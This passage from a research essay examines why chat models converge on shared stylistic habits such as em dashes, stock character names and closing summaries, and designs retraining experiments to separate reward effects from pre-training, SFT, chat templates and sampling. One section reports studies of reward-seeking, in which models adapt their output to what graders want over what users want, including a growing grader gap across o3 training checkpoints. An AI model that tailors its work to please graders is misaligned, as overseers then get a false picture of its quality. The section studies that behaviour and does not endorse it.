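| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 | 96% | 74% |

The win rates measure how often an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. They fell sharply, so much of the recovered variety probably consisted of bad summaries. The exception therefore gives little reason to expect that removing the reasoning will produce answers that are both varied and good, but it contradicts the claim that removing the reasoning had no effect.

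The test also can't support a general conclusion about inference, because it tried only one change, switching off the reasoning, and none of the prompts asked for variety. Prompts that do ask for variety have had more success. For example, Zhang and colleagues used verbalized sampling to recover about two thirds of a base model's diversity.

Springer and colleagues tested two such methods on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All the models wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and an AI judge labelled each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other features. The chat models either brainstormed ideas before writing or wrote several stories in the same conversation, with an instruction to make them different. Both methods increased variety, especially the second, but the chat models' stories were still less varied than those of their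 base models.

The remaining gap tended to be wider for larger models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger chat models wrote less varied stories, except that variety stayed about the same across sizes when Llama chat models wrote several stories together. Karouzos and colleagues' results all come from models with 7 billion parameters, so the much larger commercial models may lose more variety than Olmo 3 did. However, the size comparisons used the companies' finished chat models, so they can't show which stage would be responsible.

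In an unusually successful example from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the prompt imitated a Python session that printed a random number, and text-davinci-002 spread its choices more evenly than davinci did. The effect was much weaker when the same code appeared inside a chat. The model could still produce a nearly even spread of numbers, but it seldom did so in the format that most people use.

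## What other causes could make chat models sound alike?

A base model has had no preference training, so comparing it with its tuned version is a natural place to start. If a habit is equally strong in both, the reward didn't strengthen it.

### Habits already in the base model

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* makes the boldest case that rewards aren't the cause. Its author, Rohan Mahapatra, had 13 models each write 1,000 answers to 15 essay prompts, such as one on the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headers, em dashes and "delve into", and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a sample of pre-training text. The 13 models included four pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the average of the 24 ratios for each.

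| Pair | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF don't cause the "AI voice" because none of the differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't follow. A high p-value means only that chance could have produced the difference, and a test that can't distinguish a 13-fold increase from no change would miss almost any effect. To show that two versions are equal, you would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore, say 20%, and show that the true difference is almost certainly smaller. In three of the four pairs, the average more than doubled, which is well above that threshold.

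One rare feature can dominate these averages. The tuned OLMo model's header ratio was about 2,097, which accounts for more than four fifths of the model's average. The baseline for the OLMo models was Dolma, a dataset in which Mahapatra found about 13 headers in 30 million tokens. Headers are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the baseline for the other models. Compared with the Pile, the tuned OLMo model's header ratio would be about 2.6.

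The same problem affects the only pair whose average fell. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as it appears in the Pile, and that phrase accounts for about 60% of the model's average. Without it, the tuned version's average would be at least 40% higher than the base version's.

The study also reports that the models used em dashes at 18.4% of the baseline rate. The baseline isn't unusually high, but the model counts are surprisingly low. The Pile sample has 0.38 em dashes per 1,000 tokens, close to the lowest rate among Freeburg's eight human essays. GPT-4o mini had the highest ratio, 129%, or about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 tokens, while Freeburg counted 4.16 per 1,000 words in the same model's essays, which is roughly eight times the Pile's rate. Both studies asked for essays, so a gap this large suggests that they counted differently. The 18.4% also averages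 over five base models, so it doesn't describe chat models in particular.

Even a precise comparison of these pairs wouldn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because instruction tuning usually also includes SFT. If SFT tripled the frequency of a habit and preference training then cut it to a third of that level, the comparison would show no change. The two Mistral models also come from different releases, version 0.3 for the base model and version 0.2 for the tuned one.

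Mahapatra attributes the high ratios to "context shift". The prompts ask for formal essays, while the baseline contains all kinds of text, and "in conclusion" is more common in essays than on the average web page. This probably explains much of the measured excess, and a phrase used because it suits an essay isn't a stylistic attractor. Mahapatra adds that formatting reinforces itself, since a text that already has one header is likely to get another. That could create a real habit without any reward, but the study doesn't test it.

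As a remedy, Mahapatra pre-trained small models with a bonus for spreading probability over more words. The largest bonus moved the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.78, closer to the ideal of 1. It also raised perplexity from 48 to 787, which means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 787 equally likely tokens. A better ratio doesn't show that the model writes more naturally, because a program that drew words at random at their usual frequencies would get nearly perfect ratios for single words.

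Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, controlled for context much better. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with the author's own. They scored both on broad dimensions of style, such as how narrative or conversational the writing is, and allowed for human authors also changing style partway through a text. Most models drifted towards denser, more informational prose. According to the summary in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), base models generally matched the human style better than tuned models did.

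This is evidence that tuning changes style, although the task favours base models, which are built to continue text. The tuned models also needed an instruction to continue in the same style for at least 5,000 words, which may have affected their writing.

The direction in which models differ from human writers can depend on the genre. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), all but one of the models wrote academic text that was more narrative than the human versions, but some wrote creative text that was less narrative. Averaging over genres could hide both differences.

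### Markdown and the em dash

Pre-training text may determine which habits a model can develop, even if tuning determines how strong they become. Freeburg's theory that the em dash comes from markdown is one such explanation.

To test this theory, Freeburg asked twelve models for essays with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. If the theory is right, the instruction should remove headers and bullet points but not em dashes, because a dash is also ordinary punctuation. The headers and bullet points almost completely disappeared. Em dashes mostly survived in GPT-4.1 (10.62 per 1,000 words without the instruction and 9.10 with it) and DeepSeek V3 (6.95 and 5.41), but they fell by 98% in Claude Opus 4.6 and disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

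Freeburg attributes the high rates to later training that amplified the markdown habit, and the low rates to later training that suppressed it. Freeburg acknowledges that almost any result would fit this account. The dashes that remained in GPT-4.1's output aren't strong evidence either, because an instruction about headers and lists gives little reason to expect fewer dashes, wherever the model learned them. When Freeburg explicitly prohibited em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

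The dash has at least two other plausible origins. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has suggested that models picked it up from nineteenth-century books, and Freeburg considers whether raters find it articulate. The three explanations could all be true.

Post-training seems to have a large influence on how often models use em dashes. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a few and the tuned version used none. GPT-5.4 used 1.43 per 1,000 words, about a seventh of GPT-4.1's rate. Freeburg also cites a 2024 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to user preferences. But companies also differ in their SFT data and other methods, so the variation between models doesn't show that RLHF is responsible.

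### Copying from other chatbots

Chat models trained with different rewards can still develop the same habits if their developers took SFT examples from the same few models. Olmo 3's Think models, for instance, were trained on examples from only two. A small team of human annotators could have a similar effect, although Juzek and Ward found no regional variety of English that would explain the models' use of words like "delve".

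Hamilton and Mimno broke down the stories in Olmo 3's later training data by source. At least one of their eleven typical words appeared in 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The share was 6.9% in a dataset whose name suggests that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, and 20.4% in a dataset of requests with several constraints. The teacher model could explain these differences, but so could the requests, which also varied between datasets.

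A base model can also learn chatbot mannerisms before anyone fine-tunes it, because web pages collected since late 2022 include chatbot answers. Milička and colleagues therefore included davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as one relatively uncontaminated by chatbot text. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which lacks the radioactive contamination found in later steel.

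Some of the figures in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* fit this explanation. Pythia 410M, which was trained on the Pile, a dataset published in 2020, had an average ratio of 1.13. The four newer base models ranged from 2.94 to 12.39. One of them had a 178-fold excess of "delve into", as you might expect if its training text included chatbot essays. But Pythia was also the smallest model, and Mahapatra compared it with its own training data, which would tend to bring its ratios closer to 1.

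Like SFT examples, chatbot text on the web can spread the effects of one company's reward to another company's models. If RLHF taught one chatbot to overuse "delve" and its answers spread across the web, another company's base model could learn the same habit before any preference training.

### The chat template

A chat template is the set of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its answer should begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same requests with and without their templates. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the answers were more varied without the template. On one set of story openings, for example, the mean embedding distance for Llama 3 8B doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so training can't explain the difference.

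One of the five models was the SFT version of Tülu 3, which had no preference training. On the same story openings, its variety rose from 0.39 to 0.56 without the template, so the template can reduce variety even without RLHF.

The markers themselves matter less than whether the prompt looks like a chat. Replacing them with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. Plain "user" and "assistant" labels increased it more, but still produced less variety than the request alone.

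Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model twice on the same examples, once with a template and once without. The table shows how varied the outputs were on three sets of story prompts.

| Training examples | Test requests | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With template | With template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| With template | Bare | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 |
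| Bare | Bare | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 |

They conclude that training without a template preserves as much variety as removing it afterwards. That is roughly true for WritingPrompts, but for the other two sets, training without a template achieved less than a third of the gain in variety that came from removing it afterwards.

A likely explanation is that the template mainly tells the model to behave as an assistant. A model trained with the template partly goes back to continuing text like a base model when the template is missing. A model trained on bare requests doesn't need the template, because the request itself triggers the assistant's behaviour. This explanation is supported by a test of following format instructions, where the model trained with a template scored 31% with it and 16% without it, close to the base model's 18%. Some of the extra variety therefore probably came from the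 model ignoring the request.

The template can therefore trigger a narrow style learned in training. SFT was enough to produce that style in this experiment, but the comparison doesn't show how much a reward would have added.

### System prompts and sampling

Hidden system prompts can explain a quirk in a single product, as the Nerdy personality partly did for goblins. They don't explain habits shared by many companies' models well, unless the companies use similar prompts. Freeburg sent requests without a system prompt and still found up to 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words, in long essays by GPT-4.1.

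Sampling settings can make an existing preference much stronger. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 names its hero Elias 26.5% of the time and otherwise picks among 100 other names with equal probability. If each name is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes the model choose Elias 63% of the time.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-p sampling, a common version, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen limit. If four names have probabilities of 60%, 32%, 5% and 3%, a limit of 90% keeps only the first two, and their probabilities rise to 65% and 35%. The other two names can never appear in the model's stories.

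Neither setting determines which name a model favours, and neither is necessary for repetition. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) found that gpt-3.5-turbo kept using the names Amara, Rachel and Mary even at a temperature of 1.0. Raising the temperature may not help much. Yun and colleagues found that it increased variety, but less so when the chat template was present.

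### Where do Elara and Elias come from?

Characters' names are a good way to test these explanations because they are easy to count and a story rarely requires a particular one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) draws on 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. On average, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages.

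The models didn't use names in proportion to how common they are among real people. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most common in official records. In French, Leo was the most common name in both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of generated characters and 0.7% of births.

Older models' habits also count against a simple explanation from pre-training text. Hamilton found that gpt-3.5-turbo repeated its favourite names more than two earlier OpenAI models did, even when the prompt described a different kind of author. One of those earlier models, text-davinci-003, had also been trained with RLHF. Today's models favour different names again, although English fiction can't have changed that much in a few years. Something that varies between models must therefore affect which names they favour. Candidates include the SFT examples,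 the reward and newer web text.

Hamilton and Mimno measured how common these words were at different points in Olmo 3's training. The table gives uses per million words, with "lighthouse" for comparison. The last column combines stories from Olmo 3 and three commercial models.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training | Fiction in later training | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
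| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The name "Elara" was 90 times as common in the later training stories as in pre-training fiction, and 11 times as common in the generated stories as in the later training stories. For "lighthouse", the first increase was about twofold and the second about 300-fold. Imitating the later training data could therefore explain much more of the excess for "Elara" than for "lighthouse".

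Even the lighthouse figure doesn't rule out imitation, because the training stories respond to many kinds of request. Most of the stories derived from WildChat may be about existing characters or specific plots. If the few that respond to a simple "write a story" are mostly about lighthouses, a model that imitated its data perfectly would also write about lighthouses when given that prompt. Hamilton and Mimno didn't separate the training stories by type of request.

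Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern from the models' output back to its source documents. This overstates the finding, since Hamilton and Mimno concluded that the words' frequency in the data couldn't explain the pattern. Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute the repetition to preference training, but they rely on earlier research and don't test this.

In their own experiments, they banned each model's 20 most common names, which reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to about 1.6%. Most of the remaining repetition came from names that became common after the ban, such as Hemlock for Gemma 3 27B. They say the new names concentrated "just as heavily" as the old ones, but the most common name's share fell to 8%.

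A reward or dataset that specifically favoured Elara would explain why the models originally favoured that name, but not why Hemlock replaced it. The replacements suggest that the models choose from a narrow range of names in general.

The models can produce many other names. In another condition, each model wrote its story with placeholders, then filled them by verbalized sampling from five sets of names, and the chance of a shared name fell to 0.8%. When the models filled in the placeholders without verbalized sampling, Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models. Asking the model to avoid clichéd names didn't help, nor did letting it reason first.

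These results make ordinary popularity an unlikely cause, but SFT examples, chatbot text on the web and rewards all remain possible. None of these studies tested whether a reward model scores a story higher when its heroine is called Elara.

### Readers and a moving baseline

Some of the apparent sameness may come from readers' expectations. Suppose 40 out of 100 chatbot articles and 30 out of 100 human ones contain an em dash. A reader who has heard that the dash is a sign of AI will suspect that chatbots wrote all 70. If the reader never learns who wrote them, the 30 wrong guesses will seem to confirm the rule as much as the 40 correct ones.

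A feature's reputation can also influence whether researchers count it, and some well-known features may turn out to be rare. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, none of the 13 models began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely" anywhere in a large sample, although both words are known as chatbot habits. Chatbots may still overuse them in conversation, where these words are probably more common than in essays. However, readers' expectations can't explain results that a program counted, such as lighthouses appearing in half of 20,000 stories.

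People may also start to write more like chatbots, which would change the human baseline. Suppose again that people use a word 10 times per million words and a model uses it 500 times. If people pick up the word from chatbots and use it 25 times, the ratio falls from 50 to 20 even though the model hasn't changed. Removing machine-written text from the baseline wouldn't fix this, because people wrote the text that contains the extra uses. If people instead avoid the word for fear of sounding like a chatbot and use it only 5 times, the ratio rises to 100.

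Mahapatra says human writing may be changing in this way but doesn't measure it. The problem mostly doesn't affect the evidence on names, because the novels in Hamilton and Mimno's comparison date from 2007 to 2021 and the American name records that Mozo Quesada and colleagues used end in 2008. Comparing two checkpoints of one model avoids the problem completely, because neither count depends on human text.

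## How should an experiment separate the reward from the other causes?

The most direct test is to train the same model several times, changing only whether the reward favours the habit. OpenAI published no such comparison for its goblins, and Peng and colleagues said their own study lacked controlled retraining. Anyone who can fine-tune an open model could run this test. Suppose the habit is a closing summary, which appears in 5% of a model's answers after SFT and 8% after preference training.

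### Setting up the comparison

The researcher looks for candidate habits on one set of prompts and measures them on another. The habit that grew most in the first set probably did so partly by chance, so it will tend to look weaker on new prompts. The test prompts should also include kinds that the preference data lacks. If every preference pair answers a request for advice, then testing on stories and bug reports can show whether the habit spreads.

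Every version of the model should start from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same training prompts, number of updates, KL penalty, system prompt and temperature. The training method also has to stay the same, since Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000. If the experiment uses separate reward models, their scores need a similar spread, because larger score differences weaken the effect of a given KL penalty.

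The experiment has six versions, or arms.

| Arm | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The original preference pairs | Reproduce the habit |
| Sham | The original pairs, plus pairs that differ only in an unrelated feature, with random labels | Measure the effect of adding edited text |
| Neutralised | The original pairs, plus pairs that differ only in a closing summary, labelled to make the reward indifferent to summaries | Remove the preference |
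| Low boost | The same texts as the neutralised arm, with labels that mildly favour summaries | Add a small dose of the preference |
| High boost | The same texts again, with labels that strongly favour summaries | Add a large dose |
| Imitation | SFT on the chosen answers only | Measure the effect of examples without comparisons |

The labels determine how much the reward favors the summary. In the standard equation for training a reward model, random labels produce a score difference of ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. If the summary wins 60% of the time (the low boost), the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and if it wins 75% of the time (the high boost), the difference is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. With β at 0.5, the formula for the best possible policy predicts that a starting share of 5% would rise to 11% with the low boost and 32% with the high boost.

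Random labels may only weaken the preference, because the original pairs still favour summaries. The researcher can shift the new labels slightly against summaries until the reward model gives the two responses in a minimal pair equal scores on average. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses similarly calibrated labels to stop a model learning style from pairs meant to teach it facts.

Other methods of neutralising a feature are less dependable. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text, but the reward model still preferred bold text in 57.5% of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues always put the feature in the losing answer, which can overcorrect. *Patterning in Practice* gives existing pairs different weights, which avoids artificial text but can also overcorrect. The researcher has to check the result of any method on minimal pairs before training a policy.

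The imitation arm matters because training on chosen answers can teach a model a habit even if raters are indifferent to it. If SFT on those answers also raises the share from 5% to 8%, the model could have learned the habit by imitation alone.

Repeating the main arms from another SFT checkpoint would test whether the result depends on the starting point. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) varied the starting point to study a different question, running DPO both on unchanged models and on models first fine-tuned on human answers. In both cases, DPO made real human responses less probable.

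For each arm, the researcher should record the share of answers with the habit (A), the average number of uses in those answers (B) and the average length in characters (L). Peng and colleagues use these to break down the density of a phrase:

uses per 10,000 characters = 10,000 × A × B / L.

A phrase's density can rise because the model uses it in more answers, repeats it more within an answer, or writes shorter answers that contain it.

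### Why five training runs matter more than ten thousand answers

If the finite number of answers were the only source of error, the number needed per arm would be

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. For shares of 5% and 8%, n is about 1,060.

But 1,060 answers from one trained model are evidence about that model, and another run with the same reward would produce a slightly different one. The random seed changes such things as the order of the training data and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model samples. The standard error of the difference between two arms is therefore

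√[2(s² + v/m)/k],

where s is the standard deviation between runs, v is the average of p(1 − p) for the two arms, m is the number of answers per run, and k is the number of runs per arm. Suppose s is 1.5 percentage points.

| Runs per arm | Answers per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1,060 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.0 points |

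Increasing the sample from 1,060 to 10,000 answers barely reduces the error if all the answers come from one run, but spreading the 10,000 answers over five runs halves it.

Extra answers can make a comparison of single runs more misleading. Suppose the reward has no effect and both arms average 5%. A test that ignores the variation between runs would find a significant difference 42% of the time with 1,060 answers per arm, and 78% of the time with 10,000. With more answers, the test measures each model more precisely, so it more often detects differences between runs that the reward didn't cause.

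With five runs per arm and 2,000 answers per run, a test that treats each run as one observation would detect the 3-point difference about 74% of the time. Six runs per arm would raise this to about 83%.

The assumed variation is realistic. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for replying in the user's dialect and repeated the training four times. Their score is 0 if the model ignores the user's dialect and 1 if its replies differ as much as the users' requests do. The score rose by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027 compared with controls. The standard deviation of these gains is about three quarters of their average, which is similar to the ratio in the example.

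The reported confidence interval for the average gain is 0.032 to 0.058, but it reflects variation between requests. An interval calculated from the four runs would be about −0.01 to 0.09. All four gains are positive, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Reinforcement learning can be even less stable. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and measured what it calls behavioural dependence. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant against that run's own controls. A researcher with only one run could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

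Re-testing a finished model doesn't reveal how much results vary between training runs. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), three runs of the same style training raised a measure of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Re-testing one of the checkpoints changed its result by only 0.013 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likewise reports that the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

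Some training gives much more consistent results across seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared DPO with the SFT model from the same seed and found an average gain of 0.089 on one measure, with a standard deviation of 0.010 over five seeds. A pilot with three runs of the original arm would give a rough idea of how many runs the full experiment needs.

Six arms with five seeds each require 30 runs. If that is too many, the neutralised and sham arms should get most of the runs, because the main test compares them. If an arm uses a reward model, each repetition should retrain that model too. Otherwise, all five policies would share any quirks that arose by chance when a single reward model was trained.

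### From results to causes

The table also includes the base model, the SFT checkpoint, and tests that change a finished model's system prompt or sampling settings.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Summaries are rarer in the neutralised arm than in the sham arm, and more common with each boost | The reward's preference for summaries |
| Summaries increase equally in the original, sham and neutralised arms, but not in the imitation arm | Another effect of preference training, such as a reward for length |
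| Summaries increase equally in the original, neutralised and imitation arms | Examples in the chosen answers |
| Summaries are rare in the base model but already common at the SFT checkpoint | SFT data |
| Summaries are equally common in the base model when it writes comparable text | Pre-training data |
| Summaries become rare when the same model runs without its system prompt | System prompt |
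| Summaries become rare at a temperature of 1 without truncation | Sampling settings |

Causes can interact. A reward might make a habit only slightly more common until developers tell the model to be playful in a system prompt, as may have happened with OpenAI's goblins. Testing every arm with and without the system prompt would reveal this interaction.

If making the reward neutral to summaries has no effect on how often they appear, another arm that makes it neutral to length would show whether the reward produces summaries indirectly, by favouring longer responses. Habits learned from the SFT data may also come from another company's reward.

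An observed difference of zero would not rule out a real effect. With a standard error of 1 point and five runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 points in each direction, so the result would still be compatible with a real effect of 2 points.

### Experiments that plant a preference

Researchers have tried parts of this design by adding a known preference to the training data and checking whether the trained model showed it. Kou and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, which almost never replied in a user's dialect. They added DPO pairs in which the chosen reply was a version of the rejected one in African American English or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. The controls received the same number of extra pairs in Standard English.

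On dialect features that the added pairs did not teach, the model stayed level with the controls when those pairs made up 0.8% or 14% of the data. At 33%, a dose the researchers added after registering their plan, the habit increased in all four runs. They had expected it to grow gradually with the dose instead.

The reward for matching the user also partly taught the model to use dialect with everyone. Replies to people who wrote in Standard English contained between 0.10 and 1.06 of the trained dialect features per 100 words, depending on the run, while the controls' replies contained none.

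Zhang, Xiong and colleagues needed much less data to give a reward model a preference for lists. When pairs favouring lists made up 0.14% of the data, the model's win rate for lists rose from 51.0% to 71.5%. With ten times as many of these pairs, it rose only to 79.5%.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured the reward, using win rates, while Kou and colleagues measured the policy by scoring it. How common a style was before training probably matters too, because lists were already common in the models Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained, while dialect was almost absent from the model Kou and colleagues used.

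*RM-Bench* (2024) compared existing reward models instead of planting a preference. It trained policies using PPO with the same data and settings but different reward models. Reward models that were better at rewarding substance over style tended to produce policies with less style bias. But reward models can differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one that changes a single preference.

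### Habit or reward-seeking?

A reward can affect style in two ways. It can reinforce a habit that persists whatever the model believes about its training, or it can teach the model to work out what graders want and adjust its style to match. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research call the second tendency reward-seeking, and developed a test for it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, that described what different parties wanted.

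Suppose the documents claim that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds that the documents may simply have brought list comprehensions to the model's attention.

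To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of each model. One learned that graders preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

Both copies receive equally many mentions of comprehensions, so the effect of merely mentioning them should cancel out. A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference over the user's.

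They validated the test on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

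They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) used a closely related method. According to Højmark and colleagues, it gave a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model generalised to behave accordingly. A model might therefore adopt a style because it learned from text that reward models favour it, even if its own reward never did. The retraining experiment controls for this because all arms start with the same beliefs.

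The test for reward-seeking can't replace retraining. A large gap would mean that a style depends on the model's current beliefs about graders, but a style with no gap could still be a habit that a past reward reinforced, since such a habit need not involve any belief about graders.

### Designs for outsiders

People who can't train a model can still compare open checkpoints from different training stages, as Karouzos and colleagues did in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. The prompts and sampling settings should be the same for every checkpoint. With only one run per recipe and different data at each stage, this comparison can show at which stage a change appears, but not what caused it.

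Checkpoints also allow a more sensitive test than counting phrases. Take a minimal pair in which y₁ has a closing summary and y₂ does not, and calculate

[ln π_DPO(y₁) − ln π_SFT(y₁)] − [ln π_DPO(y₂) − ln π_SFT(y₂)].

A positive result means that DPO raised the probability of the version with the summary relative to the version without it. This can reveal a shift too small to see in sampled answers.

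Kou and colleagues applied a version of this test to ten open model lines. The models' replies rarely contained dialect after DPO, so counts alone couldn't show whether the training treated dialects differently. The probabilities of replies, adjusted for length and for how likely each reply already was, suggested that DPO favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish in all ten lines. But the researchers chose this analysis after registering their plan, and the registered analysis gave a clear result in only two lines. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the unadjusted result pointed the other way.

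Outsiders can run another test with a public reward model. They sample eight answers to each of many prompts and keep the highest-scoring answer to each. If 5% of all answers contain a summary and summaries don't affect the score, about 5% of the kept answers should contain one. If answers with a summary always score higher than answers without one, the share would be 34%. This measures the effect of selection by a reward without any training.

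*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links such scores to real training. It divides prompts by whether a public reward model favours sycophantic answers, then compares an SFT model with an RLHF model trained from the same starting point. The same design would work for summaries. If the reward is responsible, RLHF should increase summaries more on prompts where the reward model favours them.

This approach is limited because a commercial developer's reward may differ from any public one. Public reward models can also favour the styles of familiar models. Fein and colleagues estimate that this sensitivity is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models. Using minimal pairs and several different reward models reduces the risk of mistaking a bias towards familiar styles for a preference about summaries.

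Outsiders can send a commercial model the same prompts with and without a system prompt, if the developer's API allows it. A habit that disappears without the system prompt came at least partly from it, while a habit that remains could come from any stage of training.

Comparing releases over time is the weakest design, because a new version may change the data, reward, prompt and model size together. The comparison is more useful when a developer announces a specific change. Companies often withdraw old versions, so outsiders should save each version's answers to a fixed set of prompts while it is still available.

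### A return test

A habit is an attractor in the strict sense if the model returns to it after a disturbance. To test for this, the researcher writes the first 100 words of an answer in another style and lets the model continue. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to keep that style, so the model can't be returning to its habit because it stopped following one.

Suppose a model normally uses 8 "not X, but Y" contrasts per 1,000 words. After an opening with no contrasts, its rate might rise to 4 after another 100 words, 6 after 200 and 7 after 300. The gap from the normal rate halves every 100 words, following

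gap after t words = starting gap × 2^(−t/h),

where h, the half-life, is 100 words. A short half-life means that the habit comes back quickly.

The researcher should also try an opening with too many contrasts, such as 20 per 1,000 words. The same half-life then predicts rates of 14, 11 and 9.5 at the same points. If a model just uses more contrasts as an answer goes on, its rate would rise after the low opening but wouldn't fall after the high one. Approaching the same rate from both directions is therefore much better evidence of an attractor than a rise alone.

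Style also changes over the course of an answer, so the comparison should use undisturbed answers at the same position. The test needs many continuations because, at the normal rate, a 100-word continuation contains only 0.8 contrasts on average. A sample of 500 would contain about 400 contrasts, with a random error of about 5%.

The researcher runs the test on the sham and neutralised arms to find out whether the reward created the attractor. If the sham arm settles at 8 contrasts per 1,000 words and the neutralised arm at 5, the reward raised the level the model returns to. If both settle at 8 but the sham arm reaches it in half as many words, the reward strengthened the pull towards that level. As with simple counts, each arm needs several training runs.

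### Threats to validity

Style and quality are hard to separate. A closing summary may help readers of a long answer, so neutralising the preference for it could make the model less useful. Human judges should compare the quality of answers across the arms, and the researcher should report results separately for long and short answers.

Equal counts of a feature in chosen and rejected answers don't guarantee a neutral reward either. *Style-Debiased DPO* explains that a model can learn a style preference from the style's correlation with quality. Suppose the chosen answer in half the pairs is far better and has a summary, while in the other half it is only slightly better and the rejected answer has the summary. The model soon learns to rank the first group correctly, so the closer pairs have more influence on later updates. Those pairs favour answers without summaries, so the model may learn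 to avoid summaries even though they are equally common in chosen and rejected answers.

The researcher should count related endings, such as "In summary" and "The key point is", as well as the one the labels target, because the model may replace one habit with another.

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Kou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model for their retraining, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues lacked the resources to run PPO and iterative DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. Small models can also vary more between runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points across seeds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and at most 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The three training settings still ranked in the same order with every seed on the smaller model, but stylistic habits may not be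 as consistent as coding accuracy.

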